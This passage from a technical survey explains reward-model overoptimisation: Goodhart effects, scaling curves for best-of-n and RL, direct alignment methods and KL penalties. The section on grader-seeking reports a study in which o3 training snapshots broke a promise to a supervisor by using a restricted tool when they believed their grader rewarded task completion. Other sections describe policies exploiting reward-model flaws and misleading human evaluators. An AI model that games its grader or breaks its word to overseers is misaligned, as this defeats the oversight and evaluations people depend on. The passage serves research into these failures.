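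Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone responds to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In a well-known story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. With a reward model, the adversary could be the policy itself, if it can work out what the reward model scores highly and act on it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that the patterns they had measured might stop holding once models could.

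### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several papers prove that imperfect proxies fail under broad conditions, but how well those conditions describe reward models varies.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of what the designers care about. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about four things but optimise only two, advertising revenue and engagement quality. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The starting values below are made up to show how optimisation could proceed.

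| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, diversity and well-being lose less than the other two attributes gain, so total value rises. Later they lose more, and total value falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, it pushes every attribute the proxy omits to its minimum. The harm can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep offsetting the loss.

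The proof assumes that attributes compete for limited resources. This is only partly true of written answers, because a clearer answer can also be more correct. A policy may still have to trade one quality against another once it has made the easy improvements. The proof also assumes that the omitted attributes have no effect on the proxy, whereas a reward model trained on overall judgements usually reflects most qualities to some degree. The proof applies best when a quality hardly affects the score, as may happen with coherence if nearly every answer in the training data is coherent.

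Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy can be completely safe. They call a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This is much harder to achieve than ranking every answer correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Proxy score |
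|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly and overrates only C. A policy that always gives B has an average quality and score of 1. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an average quality of 0.8 but an average score of 1.2. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers quality, so the proxy is hackable.

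If a policy can choose any mixture of answers, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist when there are a finite number of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a mild condition on how the policies' behaviour differs.

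A language model can adjust its probabilities almost continuously, so the negative result applies to it. But a proxy counts as hackable if even one harmful policy change would raise its score, whether or not training would make that change. In the example, maximising the proxy leads to always giving C, which is the best answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the example is not hackable by this definition.

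In practice, the effect of harder optimisation depends on the route it takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) describes this route geometrically. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards higher proxy reward initially raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

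For a single prompt with three possible answers, the possible policies form a triangle. Suppose answers A, B and C have true quality 0, 3 and 2, and proxy scores 0, 2 and 3. The policy starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest.

| Stage | Probability of A, B, C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
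| A eliminated | 0%, 40%, 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The early gains come from dropping A, which is worst by both measures. After that, the only way to raise the score is to replace B with C, which lowers quality. Optimising against a reward model may follow a similar course, first removing plainly bad answers and then choosing among the rest according to the reward model's mistakes. In this example, quality falls from its peak but ends above its starting level, so stopping early would give the best result.

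Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards to see how common such declines are. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. That isn't an estimate for language models, whose reward models come from human judgements rather than random numbers.

The geometry also explains why declines are less likely when the two directions are close together. But in tasks with many steps, a decline can happen even when they are close. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent should pass through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can earn that reward again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there.

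Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a designer would have to specify to prevent such failures. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed proxy for outcomes in the world. Random behaviour is mostly harmless in their setting, since a robot with an untrained controller just falls over. But a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world disastrously. They prove that a safe proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

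$$\frac{1}{p} \times \mathrm{KL}(V \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here $V$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the performance an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. The KL divergence compares two yes-or-no events with probabilities $V$ and $\varepsilon$. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities. When $p$ is small, the designer has to specify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be out of reach.

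With $V = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent running a company's software, describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, so it is uncertain how much the theorem matters in practice.

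The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. If this were true of answers, a reward model could never judge an answer it hadn't seen in training. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

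If a group instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable. The factor $1/p$ drops from a million to about 1.6, and the required information falls with it.

The same paper includes a more favourable result, called Goldilocks' law. Even when a designer can supply only a little information, some proxy will improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The catastrophe theorem therefore concerns very capable agents that optimise without restraint, which is far from choosing the best of 16 answers to a question.

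### When a model works out what its grader wants

None of these proofs requires a policy to know that a scorer exists. A policy can learn to write long answers simply because long answers earned high rewards. A model can instead act on beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), published by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in July 2026, studies this behaviour and calls it reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic evaluation or a monitor of a deployed system.

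Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A coding model may hack its reward out of habit, having learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model might never cheat if it believes that its grader rewards honest work. A model acting from habit and one seeking reward can therefore behave identically until the model's beliefs about the grader change. The reward-seeking model should then change its behaviour, while the habit should persist.

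The researchers tested this by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks stating, for example, that graders reward one way of writing loops in code while users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse, then compared the code that the two copies wrote. Telling the model in a prompt what graders reward would have been less reliable, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Giving the grader and another party opposing preferences also helps to rule out other explanations, such as that the documents made one style more memorable or led the model to think that users wanted it too.

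They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, before any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

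In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
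|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the 87% was close to the later snapshot's rate before it saw any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore hardly changed how often the model broke promises, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking them. The model's honesty thus depended heavily on what it thought its grader rewarded.

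Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and each responded most to the party it had learned to please. Another version, which a different group had trained to hack rewards, shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model shifted much less, so learning to hack doesn't always produce strong reward-seeking.

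The study gives good evidence that training can make a model act on beliefs about its grader, but weaker evidence of adversarial Goodhart against the reward models that score helpfulness. The documents described the kind of automatic grader used with verifiable rewards, the snapshots had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. In the main experiments, the model was also told what its grader preferred, so they didn't test whether it could discover a reward model's flaws by itself.

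The rarity of a flaw would offer little protection against a policy that could identify the flaw and exploit it to get a high score. In the opening example, best-of-$n$ becomes harmful only at large $n$, because just one answer in 1,000 triggers the flaw by chance. Such a policy could trigger it on the first attempt.

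## How does true quality change as optimisation increases?

As optimisation against a reward model increases, true quality usually rises and then falls. Researchers have found this pattern by tracking quality through many optimisation runs, with either people or a gold reward model judging the answers.

### Curves judged by people

In an early test, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train several summarisation policies against one reward model. They varied the weight on the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their approval fell while the predictions rose.

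The team published samples from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the reference policy, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the project's final policies. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The words "stubbornly postponees" also appeared in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a search for work, and many summaries ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

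The pleas for help may come from a weakness that the team found in a separate test. They added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. A reward model of the same size as the one behind the garbled summaries scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. People on other Reddit forums often do ask for advice, so the reward model had probably learned that such a question belongs in a good summary.

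True quality peaks sooner when the proxy is worse. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 2,048, to select summaries, scoring them with either their reward models or ROUGE, the word-overlap formula. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

Two later projects found a similar pattern with human judges. Ouyang and colleagues tried different KL penalties for InstructGPT and got the best human ratings with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor with a weight of 2, which holds the policy close to its starting point, or with no penalty. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, includes a comparison in which people supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements. As policies earned higher proxy rewards, people preferred their answers more often at first,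 then less often.

### Two formulas for the curve

The most detailed curves come from Gao and colleagues, who used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 60,000 and, separately, PPO.

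They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the gains fade and reverse. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

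The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola with slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It peaks where the slope is zero:

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the peak score, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

The next table shows two made-up scorers. Both have $\alpha = 1$, but the better one has $\beta = 0.2$ and the worse one $\beta = 0.35$.

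| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, better scorer | Gold gain, worse scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | −0.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.34 |

The better scorer's curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the gain is only 7% below its peak. The worse scorer's curve peaks at about 20 samples, and by 10,000 the answers it selects are no better than random ones.

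For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

$$d = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R = \beta d$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.7$, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The position of the peak is very sensitive to the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there to 1.79.

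Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the gold scores well up to $n = 60{,}000$. The test for reinforcement learning was less demanding because they had chosen that formula after seeing the full curves. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and checked the predictions against the later part. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. The team tried versions without this defect, but one predicted the later results worse and another needed an extra constant.

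Neither formula comes from a theory of how reward models fail. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores, so a developer cannot use the formulas to decide when to stop optimising without some measure of true quality. A developer also cannot detect the peak from the proxy score, which in these experiments kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ while the gold score fell.

### Better scorers and larger policies

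Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true quality. For best-of-$n$, both constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for one proxy size from the trend across the others.

They suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy score rises linearly with $d$, the amount by which $\alpha$ falls short of its slope corresponds to regressional Goodhart, the winner's curse. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. On this reading, a larger reward model makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar answers. The experiments fit this interpretation but don't test it directly, because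 they don't separate the two kinds of error in the answers.

More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance. More passes over the same data made almost no difference:

| Training data | Loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
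| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two rows involve the same amount of training, so the improvement came from having more distinct comparisons. The finding that larger reward models need just as many comparisons as smaller ones to get started may be specific to this setup, because other experiments at OpenAI had contradicted it.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A more capable policy might have been better at finding the scorer's weaknesses, which could have made its gold score peak earlier. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the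 result holds for much more capable policies, which might deliberately exploit the scorer.

### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

The gold score rises and falls much more slowly with KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because its KL divergence can grow much faster during optimisation. In best-of-$n$, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

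Much of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose training makes a policy write "begin" wherever it used to write "start". This raises KL divergence, but the proxy and gold scores may stay the same. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Two methods can therefore have the same KL divergence but very different amounts of optimisation. For short answers, the overestimate that Beirami and colleagues found in the usual best-of-$n$ formula distorts the comparison further.

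When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gold gain, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that human labellers rated summaries from a best-of-$n$ policy and a PPO policy about equally when the two policies had the same average reward, although the PPO policy was further from the reference policy.

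### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods can still over-optimise, using 92,000 comparisons from the Reddit summarisation data. They trained policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones.

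The experiments used three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which all widen the gap in implicit reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one. DPO's loss always falls a little more as the gap grows. IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalises the policy for overshooting it. SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. When the penalty was weak, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter policies declined almost immediately, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Policy size seems to matter more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the policy in a direct method is also the scorer, so a larger policy means a larger scorer.

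Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a parabola in KL divergence. But the best-of-$n$ formula, a parabola in $d$, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than for either formula.

Direct methods can go wrong because the comparisons contain so little information about answers outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy is equally likely to give A or B. The data contains only two comparisons, both between A and B, with each winning once. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when the two probabilities are equal.

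| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 |

These policies have the same loss, even though the second nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues show that infinitely many such solutions exist under fairly mild conditions. In practice, direct training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so other answers must become more likely. When the team trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Some of this movement may be necessary for improvement, since win rates rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely.

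Standard tests didn't reveal which policies had been optimised too far. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at predicting preferences through its implicit reward had little or no relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger policies did better on both measures. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline either. In the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, it changed which penalty weights worked best and may have made the decline worse.

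The same curve can appear when a language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions, with quality measured on a different, harder set, HealthBench-Hard. Proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The test questions in both runs were unlike the training questions, so the gold scores measure how well the gains carry over as well as how far the policy exploited its grader.

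### How much more data helps

If more comparisons make a reward model more reliable, developers should be able to optimise harder against it. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in general but found no clean rule linking their constants to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

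$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The rule comes from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. One limit on quality comes from the KL budget. The best of $n$ draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above average, and best-of-$n$ uses about $\ln n$ nats when $n$ is large. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of choosing an answer can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ over the average with $K$ nats.

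The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data gives no information about the rest. If a fraction $p$ of all answers would suit a given prompt, the policy has about $2pM$ suitable answers that it knows anything about. The best of these is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above average. Putting the two limits together gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

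Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers once gets close to this limit. It uses about $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, that ranks about 775 answers, far fewer than the 600,000 that the comparisons could have included. But taking a square root only halves the logarithm, so for large datasets the best suitable answer among those ranked comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit.

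The formula also suggests how far to optimise. If $M$ is 300,000 and $p$ is 1%, the data limit corresponds to a budget of 8.7 nats, and optimising further can't help. Doubling the data raises that budget by only 0.7 nats. Nobody knows the right value of $p$ for a real reward model, so the formula is a better guide to how the budget should grow with the data than to how large it should be.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. They also tried tilting, which reweights the same answers by the exponential of their scores. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning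 with a KL penalty, without training a policy.

They then fitted several formulas to the peaks, each with two adjustable constants. The figures below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that a formula accounts for. "Noisy" labels are random choices made with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and about a third differed from the exact labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
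|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

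Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The measured gain need not rise by exactly 40%, because the fitted curves also include a constant. The two formulas diverge more beyond the tested range. For another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, $\log M$ predicts the same improvement as for the first, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts an improvement 77% as large as the first.

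Stiennon and colleagues had found similarly slow growth with human labels. Each doubling of their data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, which is in line with $\log M$ growth. However, accuracy at predicting preferences isn't the same as the quality of optimised answers.

The theory describes the best result that the data allows, not what an ordinary reward model will do. In the proof, the ideal scorer gives an average score to every answer on which it has no data, so these answers never score higher than the best known ones, and extra optimisation neither helps nor harms. A real reward model estimates the value of unfamiliar answers from their resemblance to familiar ones. This can make it far more useful than the theory allows, but it can also lead it to overrate an answer that nobody has judged. The rule therefore predicts how high the peak can be, while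 Gao's curves also describe the decline after it.

In this experiment, the team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The team also used gold scores to find each peak. A developer wouldn't have those scores, and would gain less than the rule implies if they stopped too early or too late.

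### A gold model is not a person

Most of these precise results rely on a gold reward model, so they leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their example of such a gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Such an experiment cannot detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share. Suppose the gold score is true quality plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a separate error. Let quality and both errors be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Among 16 answers, the one with the highest proxy score has, on average, a proxy score of 3.06, a gold score of 2.04 and a true quality of 1.02. A researcher who trusted the gold model would conclude that a third of the winning proxy score was error, when two thirds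 was. If both models overrated flattery, the gold score could keep rising while flattery made the answers worse.

Gao's gold and proxy models probably share errors, since they all used the GPT-3 architecture and the team warns that reward models tend to be substantially correlated with one another. The gold model is also a reward model trained on ordinary answers, so its scores may be unreliable for the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. The measured fall in quality could therefore be steeper or shallower than the real one.

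Replacing the gold model with people doesn't fully solve the problem, because people's approval can also rise without a matching rise in quality. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, approval rose even though correctness barely changed. The evaluators' confidence was no safeguard, since after the model was trained they more often marked wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence. When the team instead optimised for correctness, wrong answers misled people far less often. The later criticism of the study's training setup applies here too, so these results may not be typical of RLHF.

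Artificial labels can also be too consistent. When *AlpacaFarm*'s developers used GPT-4 alone to imitate human raters, the simulation did not reproduce the fall in quality they had seen with people. The fall appeared once they mixed several simulated raters and added random noise. Gao and colleagues saw a fall with perfectly consistent labels, so noise can't be the only cause. Still, a test with clean labels could make a method look safer than it is. Aouad and colleagues used noisy labels, but these address only part of the concern. Their noise was independent across comparisons, so more data could average it out, but more data wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters make.

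Quality also rises and then falls when humans judge it, so the pattern is not just a product of using gold models. The experiments with human judges have too few measurements to show whether Gao's formulas hold for people, or where quality would peak for a current assistant. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

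## Does keeping the model close to its starting point prevent the drift?

Keeping the model close to its starting point only partly prevents the drift. A strong enough KL penalty stops the policy before quality collapses, but it also limits useful changes. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an enormous score while staying very close to its starting point.

### How the penalty works

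Training tries to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. As the first section noted, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

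The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is ordinary, B is good, and C exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5, but their true quality is 1, 2 and 0.

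| Penalty weight, $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 47% | 52% | 0.6% | 0.04 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 34% | 62% | 3% | 0.20 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 45% | 46% | 2.7 | 3.28 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 6.9 | 4.99 | 0.00 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the policy is better than the reference policy. At 0.5, the exploit (C) is slightly more common than the good answer (B), and at 0.25 the policy produces the exploit almost every time. If C were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, it would still overtake B, but only once $\beta$ fell below about 0.23. Rarity offers limited protection because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the change in probability.

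The penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers close to those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model should be most reliable. Those answers usually come from the reference policy or similar policies. Developers could instead keep collecting comparisons between the current policy's answers, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can be costly. They add that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, but they warn that dropping it when using a reward model risks reward hacking.

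*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that training software often applies the penalty to each token, while the score usually arrives only at the end of the answer. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer. A total of 10 nats over a 200-token answer averages only 0.05 nats per token, so a policy can move a long way through small changes in its choice of words.

### The penalty as early stopping

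Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, with several penalty weights. At the same KL divergence, they found no measurable difference in gold score between penalised and unpenalised policies, so there was no sign that the penalty steered training towards better answers. It only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would.

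The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This fits the theory, since $\pi^*$ has the highest average score of any policy at its distance from the reference policy. But the gold score didn't rise, so the extra proxy score was all error. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the team didn't use it in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm). Even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which also slows its movement away from the reference policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

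Even if the penalty only acts like early stopping, it can be useful. InstructGPT got its best human ratings with a small penalty, and did worse with none. A penalty can also make a policy settle at some distance from its starting point, so that the developer doesn't have to halt training at exactly the right step. But the developer still needs some measure of true quality to choose $\beta$, just as they would to choose when to stop. In the three-answer example, the average score rises in every row, so the score alone doesn't show that $\beta = 1$ is better than $\beta = 0.5$.

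### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty completely. Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. Under the reference policy, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. Now take a policy that gives such answers 0.5% of the time and keeps all other answers in their old proportions. Its KL divergence is

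$$0.005 \ln\frac{0.005}{0.000001} + 0.995 \ln\frac{0.995}{0.999999} \approx 0.043 - 0.005 = 0.038 \text{ nats}$$

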